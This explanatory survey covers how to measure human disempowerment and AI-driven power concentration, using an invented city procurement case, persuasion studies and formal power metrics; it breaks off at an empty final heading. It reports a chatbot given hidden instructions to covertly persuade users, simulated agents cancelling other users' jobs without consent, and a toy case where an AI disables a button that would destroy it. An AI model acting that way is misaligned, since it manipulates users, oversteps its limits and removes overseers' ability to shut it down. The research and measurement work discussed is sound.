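# Measuring human disempowerment and concentration of power caused by AI agents

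## What disempowerment and concentration of power mean

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or to influence outcomes that matter to them. Concentration of power is a rise in the share of power held by one or a few actors. Both are much older than artificial intelligence (AI) and have resulted from conquest, debt and one-party rule. Some researchers worry that AI could cause either on a much larger scale, because institutions are giving AI systems work and decisions that used to require people. Finding out whether this is happening requires measuring how much influence people have and working out how much of any change comes from AI. Both tasks depend on how the two terms are defined, and the literature uses them in more than one way.

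The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and actions with limited supervision. StateTech's *Agentic AI Turns Government Workflows Into Autonomous, Governed Systems* (2026), an article in a trade magazine tied to a technology vendor, distinguishes generative AI, which can help a local government run a chatbot or draft an email, from agentic AI, which plans, takes actions and coordinates tasks across systems. A system that writes a city's tender, collects the bids, picks a winner and orders the payment is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that explains how to bid is not.

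### A city that hands over its purchasing

An imaginary city buys road salt, school meals, software and bus repairs. It starts using AI in two small ways, both described in Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026). It classifies spending records with AI, as the procurement department in New South Wales does, and builds a chatbot for suppliers, buyers and citizens, as the Dominican Republic's procurement directorate has done. Then it brings AI into the purchasing process itself, alongside its staff, much as Cities Today's *Dallas accelerates public services with AI-powered procurement* describes for Dallas.

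The story is invented from here on. Agents start drafting specifications, scoring bids and recommending a winner, which an officer then approves. The recommendations are usually good, so officers approve them faster. A few years later, agents award every contract below a set value, negotiate with the suppliers' own agents and send the council a summary each quarter. The purchasing office has shrunk from forty people to three, none of whom has ever run a tender without agents.

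Governments are already promising limits to such a handover. In November 2026 Albania launched a centralised purchasing model, presented by Diella, the country's virtual minister (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Prime Minister Edi Rama said that technology would support every step of the process but humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. It is hard to tell from the outside how much such a promise means when technology prepares everything the human decides on. Planning Magazine describes a related scenario in which a council member asks why a model recommends investing in the wealthiest neighbourhoods first. Neither the public works department nor the planning agency can easily explain, because an outside vendor built the model.

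### Power to do things and power over people

Whether anyone in the city has lost power depends on what power is. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs draw on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

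Both definitions concern what would happen if someone pushed back, and a record of what did happen shows that only in part. Suppose the city council approves all two hundred recommendations it receives in a year. It may have agreed with every one and kept its power to refuse. Or refusal may have become impossible in practice, because nobody is left who could prepare an alternative. The minutes look the same either way. (Some researchers have tried to fix this with formal definitions of power that one could in principle compute.)

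In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales focuses on one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, by definition requires someone who is dominated. But one person can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can the patients.

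This distinction matters because AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, and gaining such power does not by itself mean that anyone else loses power. If the city's agents negotiate a 10% cut in the price of school meals, the agents have achieved something and the city has more money to spend. Even power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

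Bales names two losses besides domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to get food and shelter, form social ties and make a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Either can happen without the other. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The humans would live well but have no say in the larger course of events. Bales does not discuss cities, but a city's residents could similarly get cheap meals and smooth roads while losing all influence over what the city buys. Incapacitation could also happen without disenfranchisement, for example if the council kept full authority but a small caterer went out of business because of a scoring rule it could neither see nor appeal.

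An AI system's power to do things can still lead to losses for humans. The system might take scarce resources, or use what it has gained to control people or remake their surroundings. Bales thinks the most radical outcomes require strong assumptions, including that AI systems have goals so far-reaching in time and scale that no amount of resources is enough. Bales judges the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. This judgment concerns takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, whereas in the city people give the agents the work.

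### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People control these systems explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed human labour and thought to run, which gave people influence over them that nobody had to design. For example, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a treasury needs taxpayers with wages. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

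The thesis holds that as AI replaces human work and thought, the systems depend less on people, and both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can produce those outcomes more effectively than humans did. Losses of influence in one area lead to losses in another, because economic power brings political influence, which in turn protects economic power. Eventually, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the state in this process to countries that live on oil revenue, where the government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

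In the city, explicit control consists of the election and the council's vote on the budget. Staff in the purchasing office provided implicit control. One officer knew that the cheapest playground surface cracks in frost. Another would have refused to write a tender tailored to the mayor's cousin, or would have told a newspaper. The charter never listed these people as a safeguard, so its text stays the same when the office shrinks to three people. The resulting loss of control is structural and lasting, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational" disempowerment within single conversations with an AI assistant.

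Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off, perhaps better off than before. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to meet even basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people direct the use of 90. The economy then grows tenfold, and people direct 150 of the 1,000 units. Their share has dropped from 90% to 15%, but they command more than they did. This relative disempowerment would not show up in poverty statistics. If people directed only 20 of the 1,000 units and needed 40 to eat and keep warm, the disempowerment would be absolute.

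The thesis is an argument about where present incentives lead. *Position* (2025), the machine learning conference position paper that presents it, accepts that disempowerment is difficult to estimate. The objections to the thesis affect what one should measure.

Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, disempowerment becomes permanent when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, which could happen even amid material prosperity. A city might run 95% of its purchases through agents and remain in charge, provided it can cancel an award, change vendors or reopen its purchasing office. The blog post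 *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to AI that reliably serves human interests could even increase people's effective control, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Counting the decisions agents make is therefore a poor way to measure what people have lost. It is more informative, though harder, to measure whether people can take those decisions back.

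Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also contain conflict and organised resistance. Losing bidders sue, unions strike, and a new council wins election by promising to cancel the vendor's contract. Jedlička does not show that such resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues could reply that it gets harder as strikes become less effective. Still, a measurement scheme needs indicators that can show recovery as well as decline, or the thesis it is meant to test will be built into its design.

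### Losing power to machines and losing it to a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that the forces Kulveit and colleagues describe would take power from most people and leave it with a few, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. It reasons that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. Heads of state and of AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. The post guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is a personal estimate in a post that calls itself very rough, and the post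 also reports that the thesis proved more convincing than expected during an attempt to build the strongest case for it.

Stead and Hobbs give the fullest definition of the outcome in which a few people win. Extreme AI-driven power concentration, for them, has three components:

- **Acquisition.** AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, for instance through exclusive access to the best models or to the chips that run them.
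- **Disempowerment of the majority.** The actor uses that power to severely disempower most people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know and believe.
- **Entrenchment.** The new order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definition is demanding because all three conditions have to hold. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares are large, but they are evidence only of acquisition. A company can dominate a market without having disempowered a majority of people, and dominant companies have lost their markets before.

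Concentration of power through AI would differ most from older kinds in how entrenched it could become. Rulers and chief executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. The city's purchasing office was a small check of this kind. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would need to persuade far fewer people.

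The city could end up in either of two situations. In the first, agents from a dozen vendors trade with one another too fast for any official to follow, and neither the mayor nor the vendors' executives can explain why the city buys what it buys. Everyone has lost influence and no person has gained it. In the second, the agents obey the mayor perfectly, and he uses them to steer contracts to allies and withhold resources from the districts that voted against him. Humans as a whole have lost no influence to AI, but most residents have lost a great deal of it to the mayor.

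The table below treats influence over the city's purchases as 100 units, shared among ten people and the agents. The figures are made up.

| | AI agents | Most influential person | Other nine people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Nobody steers the agents | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| One person steers the agents | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| A mixture | 80 | 15 | 5 |

When nobody steers the agents, the human total falls from 100 to 20, but influence is as evenly spread among the ten people as before, so an index of inequality between people would not change. When one person steers them, the human total stays at 100, so tracking only that total would miss the concentration of power. Detecting both problems requires measuring the human total and the inequality between people. A mixture of the two may be the most likely case, as 80,000 Hours sees no clear line between human and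 AI power concentration and expects many scenarios to involve some of each.

Real influence does not come in units. Bales avoids calling power zero-sum partly because adding up gains and losses requires a common measure, and it is not obvious that one exists.

### Indicators, outcome measures and counterfactuals

Nobody can observe influence directly, so people who want to track it use indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for it. One possible indicator of the council's influence over purchasing is the override rate, the share of the agents' recommendations that officials change or reject. If this rate falls from 12% to 2% over three years, the officials may have stopped paying attention, or the agents may have learned what the council wants. A second indicator, such as how often an attempted override changes who gets the contract, helps to tell these explanations apart.

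An outcome measure records what has changed for people or institutions once AI is in use. Examples include how many local firms win contracts, how long a rejected bidder waits for a reason, and whether the city can still complete a purchase with the agents switched off. The agents' score on a bid-evaluation test is not an outcome measure, because it describes only the agents. A number can be both an outcome measure and an indicator. For example, the share of contracts going to small firms is an outcome, and it may also be evidence of who influences the scoring rules.

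A counterfactual is what would have happened without the cause under study. Suppose small firms held 40% of the city's contracts before the agents arrived and hold 25% now. In similar cities that kept their purchasing offices, the share fell from 40% to 32% over the same years, because large suppliers were buying up small ones everywhere. If this city would have seen the same decline without agents, the agents account for about seven of the fifteen percentage points lost. Judging whether it would have is usually the hard part, and it gets harder once every comparable city has bought agents too.

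## Why tests of AI capability do not measure human power

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a new AI model can do, usually on set tasks and before or around its release. A city worried about losing control of its purchasing could learn from the results how accurately an agent scores bids, but not whether the council could still overrule the agent. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call for a separate kind of evaluation to find that out.

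### From capability to lasting loss

Before an AI system's abilities cause anyone to lose power, an institution has to adopt the system and delegate decisions to it, rather than use it only for drafts and advice. The delegation also has to reduce people's influence over the results. The loss lasts only if people cannot reverse it.

The sequence from AI capability to a lasting loss of human power can stop at any point. Suppose an AI agent scores bids for city contracts as well as an experienced officer. The city may not buy it, because the licence costs more than the officer or because the law requires a named official to choose. If the city buys it, staff may use it only to check their arithmetic and keep picking the winners themselves. If they let the agent choose, the council may still keep most of its influence because it can cancel awards. If the council loses influence, it may regain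 it by rehiring the officers it let go.

That last remedy gets harder with time. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests that people may no longer have the skills to take decisions back, and that removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. Boudreaux adds that each act of delegation can make sense even if thousands of them leave no human really deciding anything.

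The steps affect one another, so multiplying a separate probability for each would be misleading. For example, a city that has laid off its purchasing staff is less able to judge the next agent a vendor offers, and needs it more. A more capable agent also does not always cause a greater loss of human power. A mediocre bid scorer used in five hundred cities could shift more influence than an excellent one that is never deployed.

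### How the two kinds of measurement differ

| | Capability evaluation | Measure of human power |
|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | A model, or an agent with its tools | People, offices, firms or whole populations |
| Time span | Usually hours to weeks, around a release | Often years, starting before adoption |
| Counterfactual | Often unnecessary | Necessary for blaming or crediting AI |
| Who holds the data | Testers with access to the model, and its developer | Agencies, employers, courts and technology companies |
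| Right answer | Usually exists | Usually does not |

A tester can check whether an agent found the cheapest bid that met the specification. There is no similar answer key for how much say a small caterer should have in writing that specification. Researchers can measure whether the caterer's say has shrunk, but whether it has shrunk too far is a political question.

A capability evaluation can often do without causal methods, because an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. But to establish that the agent caused a fall in the council's override rate, evaluators need a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what the rate would have been without the agent.

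Limited access to data makes it harder to measure both AI capability and human power. Anyone who can use a public model can test it, but much of the best evidence about AI stays inside companies. The evaluation organisation METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

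Companies also have data on what they delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Such figures come closer to measuring human control than test scores do, but they describe only one company, which chose what to publish.

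### Faster progress than adoption

METR's best-known capability measure is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

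Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year.

Adoption has grown more slowly than capability. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and use at work is rising gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

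Time horizons and adoption rates are only roughly comparable, because a time horizon can keep doubling while the share of firms using AI cannot pass 100%. The two would eventually have diverged even if every firm had adopted AI quickly. Still, adoption cannot be inferred from a time horizon. One reason may be that the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, and a city would not give its tenders to an agent that botched half of them, however long they took a human. Many of a city's tasks also lack the quick, checkable answers that software tasks tend to have.

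The surveys do not measure power either. A firm that uses a chatbot for emails and a firm that lets agents choose all its suppliers both count as users. Influence can shift even if profits stay flat, because a company can hand many decisions to agents without earning more. A quarter of firms could include those whose decisions affect the most people. To learn about delegation, researchers would have to ask which decisions people no longer make.

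### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Studies of persuasion show in more detail where the sequence breaks, because they have measured both what AI can do in a set conversation and what happens when people use a chatbot as they please.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three that measured changes in opinion, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, conversed by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the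 control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points further.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The result therefore depends on people being willing to read a lot of argument. The opinion conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they were part of a paid study.

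Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that users had not signed up for. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks:

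- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- **One open conversation.** Participants used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- **Control.** Participants used the unmodified chatbot throughout and ended with a conversation about autumn.

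Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question index, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95% interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. Both figures come from the same pool of participants, so differences between study populations cannot explain the gap.

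The open conversation's effect was about ten times the covert one's, and the covert chatbot's limited reach accounts for a factor of about two in that gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people the argument reached, and the open conversation was still around five times as strong. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the chatbot could not argue much without being obvious. It devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

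Even this limited reach took some effort. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. By the end, 40% still had not encountered it. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it, which would matter to a company trying this.

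The experiment does not rule out harm from covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, but they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company could give stronger instructions or train its chatbot to persuade, though it would be more likely to get caught.

The effects that did occur mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might hear the argument again before its effect fades, but neither study measured this.

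Neither study measured who gains power from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues think it could strengthen rich campaigns and the companies that supply the best models, or help small charities compete with larger ones. The covert chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so even a much stronger effect might not have swung a vote. A company with a policy aim would push everyone the same way, and a shift of one percentage point could then decide a close election.

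### When agents serve their users and the group does worse

Testing agents one at a time can also miss how they interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used four simulated settings where users share a scarce resource to compare a single coordinating agent serving all users with separate agents for each user that could message one another. It used requests that current models could handle individually, so that failures would reflect poor coordination.

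In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, and the team of separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Larger teams tended to stall. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

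Another setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. One of the team's agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before the message arrived.

These failures depend on design. In a simulated clinic where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The study is itself a capability evaluation of groups, because every test was a simulation with a known best outcome. It is evidence that good individual agents can produce a bad result together, but it can't measure human influence because the simulations had no human users.

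It does show how performance could rise while people's influence falls. In the computing setting, agents running on some models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, roughly four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A user whose job is cancelled has lost control of it even if the group gets more done. The coordinator raises a similar problem, because whoever writes its instructions can set everyone's priorities. A city that judged its agents only by total savings might well choose the arrangement that left its departments with the least influence.

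Two other experiments support testing groups as well as individuals. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could complete eight jobs between them. With two of the models, the number of jobs the group completed changed markedly when each agent was given a different random number rather than the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, so measuring the average agent's choices would have shown little difference.

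*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) attributes a similar failure to many copies of one model reacting identically to the same traffic warning. Cities that all bought the same purchasing agent might have this kind of problem, for instance if they all ordered road salt in the same week.

### Limiting AI's ability to protect human control

Some AI developers now propose to protect human control by limiting AI capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a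 measure called perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage of n words, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

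In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But loss covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly as agents. Kaplan also argues that labs could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

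These objections are about whether perplexity captures capability, but even a perfect measure of capability would be an indirect way to protect human control. The imaginary city could go from delegating a tenth of its contracts to delegating all of them while using the same model throughout, without triggering any limit on new models. The limit would also apply equally to a model that helps the council understand its contracts and one that replaces the council's staff.

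One advantage of the proposal is that a lab can measure a model's loss before releasing it, when stopping is still easy, whereas evidence of lost influence appears after people have lost it. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, labs would also use other measurements and would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. That could give institutions time to adapt. But if the aim is to keep people in control, at least one condition should concern people, such as whether hospitals and city governments that rely on today's models could still run without them.

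### Early notice

Capability tests are useful mainly because testers can run them within days of getting access to a model, long before a change in influence could show up in election results or payrolls. They can also help researchers decide what to monitor. The finding that AI persuades by supplying many claims quickly, for example, is a reason to track how often people have long, argumentative conversations with chatbots. Velez and colleagues also recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches users. High scores are a stronger reason for concern than low scores are for reassurance, because institutions sometimes delegate to systems that do the job badly.

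The advance notice that capability tests give is most valuable for collecting a baseline. Once an agent can score bids as well as an officer, a city may have only a year or two before its officers start using agents to award contracts. If the city records its override rate and similar indicators in that time, it can compare later measurements with them.

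## Defining power precisely enough to measure its loss

A council's voting record doesn't show whether it could still refuse its AI agents' recommendations. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of this kind of power, which quantify what someone could bring about. Without such a definition, claims about people losing control are imprecise. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki express the gap between AI and human control as AI's capability minus people's capacity to control it, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit.

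The formal definitions describe the world as a set of states, and what people and AI systems do moves it from one state to another. For the imaginary city, a state might record who holds each contract and how many purchasing staff are left. The definitions count different things, so they can rank the same two situations in opposite orders.

### The average value of a position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER, which they write in capitals, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a score. For each goal, one works out the best result achievable from the current state s, and then averages over many goals:

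POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward that someone starting in s could collect. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because no one can change where they start. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front converts the total to roughly an average reward per step.

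Suppose each supplier's worth to the city is a random number between 0 and 1. A city locked into one supplier gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. With k suppliers the average is k/(k + 1), so dropping from two suppliers to one reduces POWER much more than dropping from ten to nine.

The result depends heavily on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to end up in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. Whoever chooses the goals for a monitoring scheme therefore decides part of its findings. POWER can also rise through luck, without any gain in control. If every supplier became excellent overnight, the city's POWER would rise even though the city had no more choice than before.

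### The number of futures a person can choose between

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that needs no list of goals. They called it empowerment, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review the work that followed. It treats a person's actions as a signal sent into the future and measures how much information the signal could carry:

Empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

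A is the person's action, or sequence of actions, and S is what the person can observe afterwards. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, p(a), because empowerment concerns the influence a person could have. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel.

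When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. In a maze where a person can step in four directions or stay put, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but many end on the same square, and only distinct squares count. Unreliable controls lower the score. Two buttons that always work give 1 bit, but if each has the other's effect 10% of the time, they give 0.53 bits.

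If a measure leaves out goals, trivial choices count as much as important ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show this with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. The first interface has seven working switches, but none of its working controls leads to a goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the second interface, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the first interface, even though the person can't reach any of the goals with it. Similarly, a council that could set the delivery day and the colour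 of every item, but had no say over suppliers or prices, would score well.

### The number of goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back without assuming that anyone knows which goal a person has. For every goal g that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried. Call this C(g), with a discount for delay. A person's individual power is then:

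I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ

Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more than unreliable control, and the suggested value is 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses puts four outcomes within reach at 50% each, which gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

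Suppose the council might want any one of four things from its purchasing: low prices, local suppliers, less pollution or better food. Before the handover, it has a 90% chance of getting whichever one it pursues, which gives it 1.7 bits of power. Afterwards, it still has a 90% chance of getting low prices but only a 30% chance of getting each of the others, and its power falls to 0.1 bits. If the council wanted low prices, its success rate would stay at 90% despite this loss.

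A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formula from a list of conditions. For instance, adding an unreachable goal should not change a person's power, and power in two unrelated settings should add up. The paper also shows how the measure allows for human error. Suppose someone picks the option they want 87% of the time from a menu of 4, 53% of the time from a menu of 19, and 17% of the time from a menu of 100. Ignoring delay, their power is 1.6, 2.4 and 1.5 bits respectively. Empowerment ignores such mistakes, so it would rise to 6.6 bits for the longest menu. So an agent that sends an official a hundred bids without comment may leave the official with less power than one that sends twenty.

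The follow-up also combines individual scores into a figure for a population:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

A larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, P is about −0.02, although the total number of bits is the same. This makes P good at detecting people who have lost nearly all their power. But Heitzig and Potham require that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. P would therefore barely change if a mayor gained power while everyone else's score stayed the same, so concentration of power needs a separate measure.

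The metrics count goals that people can reach only with AI's help, so a city that depended completely on its agents could score very well. Heitzig and Potham designed the metrics as an objective for AI systems. In one of their toy cases, a person can do more with an AI system than without it. A system pursuing the objective would usually let the person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. One remedy they discuss is to calculate the score as if the system had a small chance of starting to act randomly or against people.

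### What a person can guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures what people could still secure if the AI system stopped helping. The system in this model can only give advice. A person's guaranteed value is:

W = maximum over the person's plans of the minimum over the adviser's messages of V

V is the value of the outcome, judged by the person's own goals. The person picks the best plan they can, and the adviser then gives whatever advice would lead to the worst outcome. The damage the adviser can do depends on e, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later, the person follows them turn by turn and could not find the route alone.

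Reliance changes from one round of advice to the next:

e(next) = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e)

The first term is the reliance left from the previous round after a fraction d has faded. The second is new reliance, which is added at rate h from the share of behaviour that is still independent. With h = 0.10 and d = 0.05, someone who starts by ignoring the advice follows it in 10% of their behaviour after one round. After two rounds, the share is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

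| Rounds of advice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share following advice (e) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.37 | 0.535 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Growth slows because less independent behaviour is left to convert. It stops when the gain, h(1 − e), equals the loss, de, at e = h/(h + d) = 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds.

To see how this affects power, suppose the person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, they do the hard task in only a share 1 − e of rounds, so the value they can guarantee themselves is 1 − e. This value falls from 1 to 0.465 after ten rounds and to a third in the long run, even though the person wants the same things as before and is still formally free to ignore every message.

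### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

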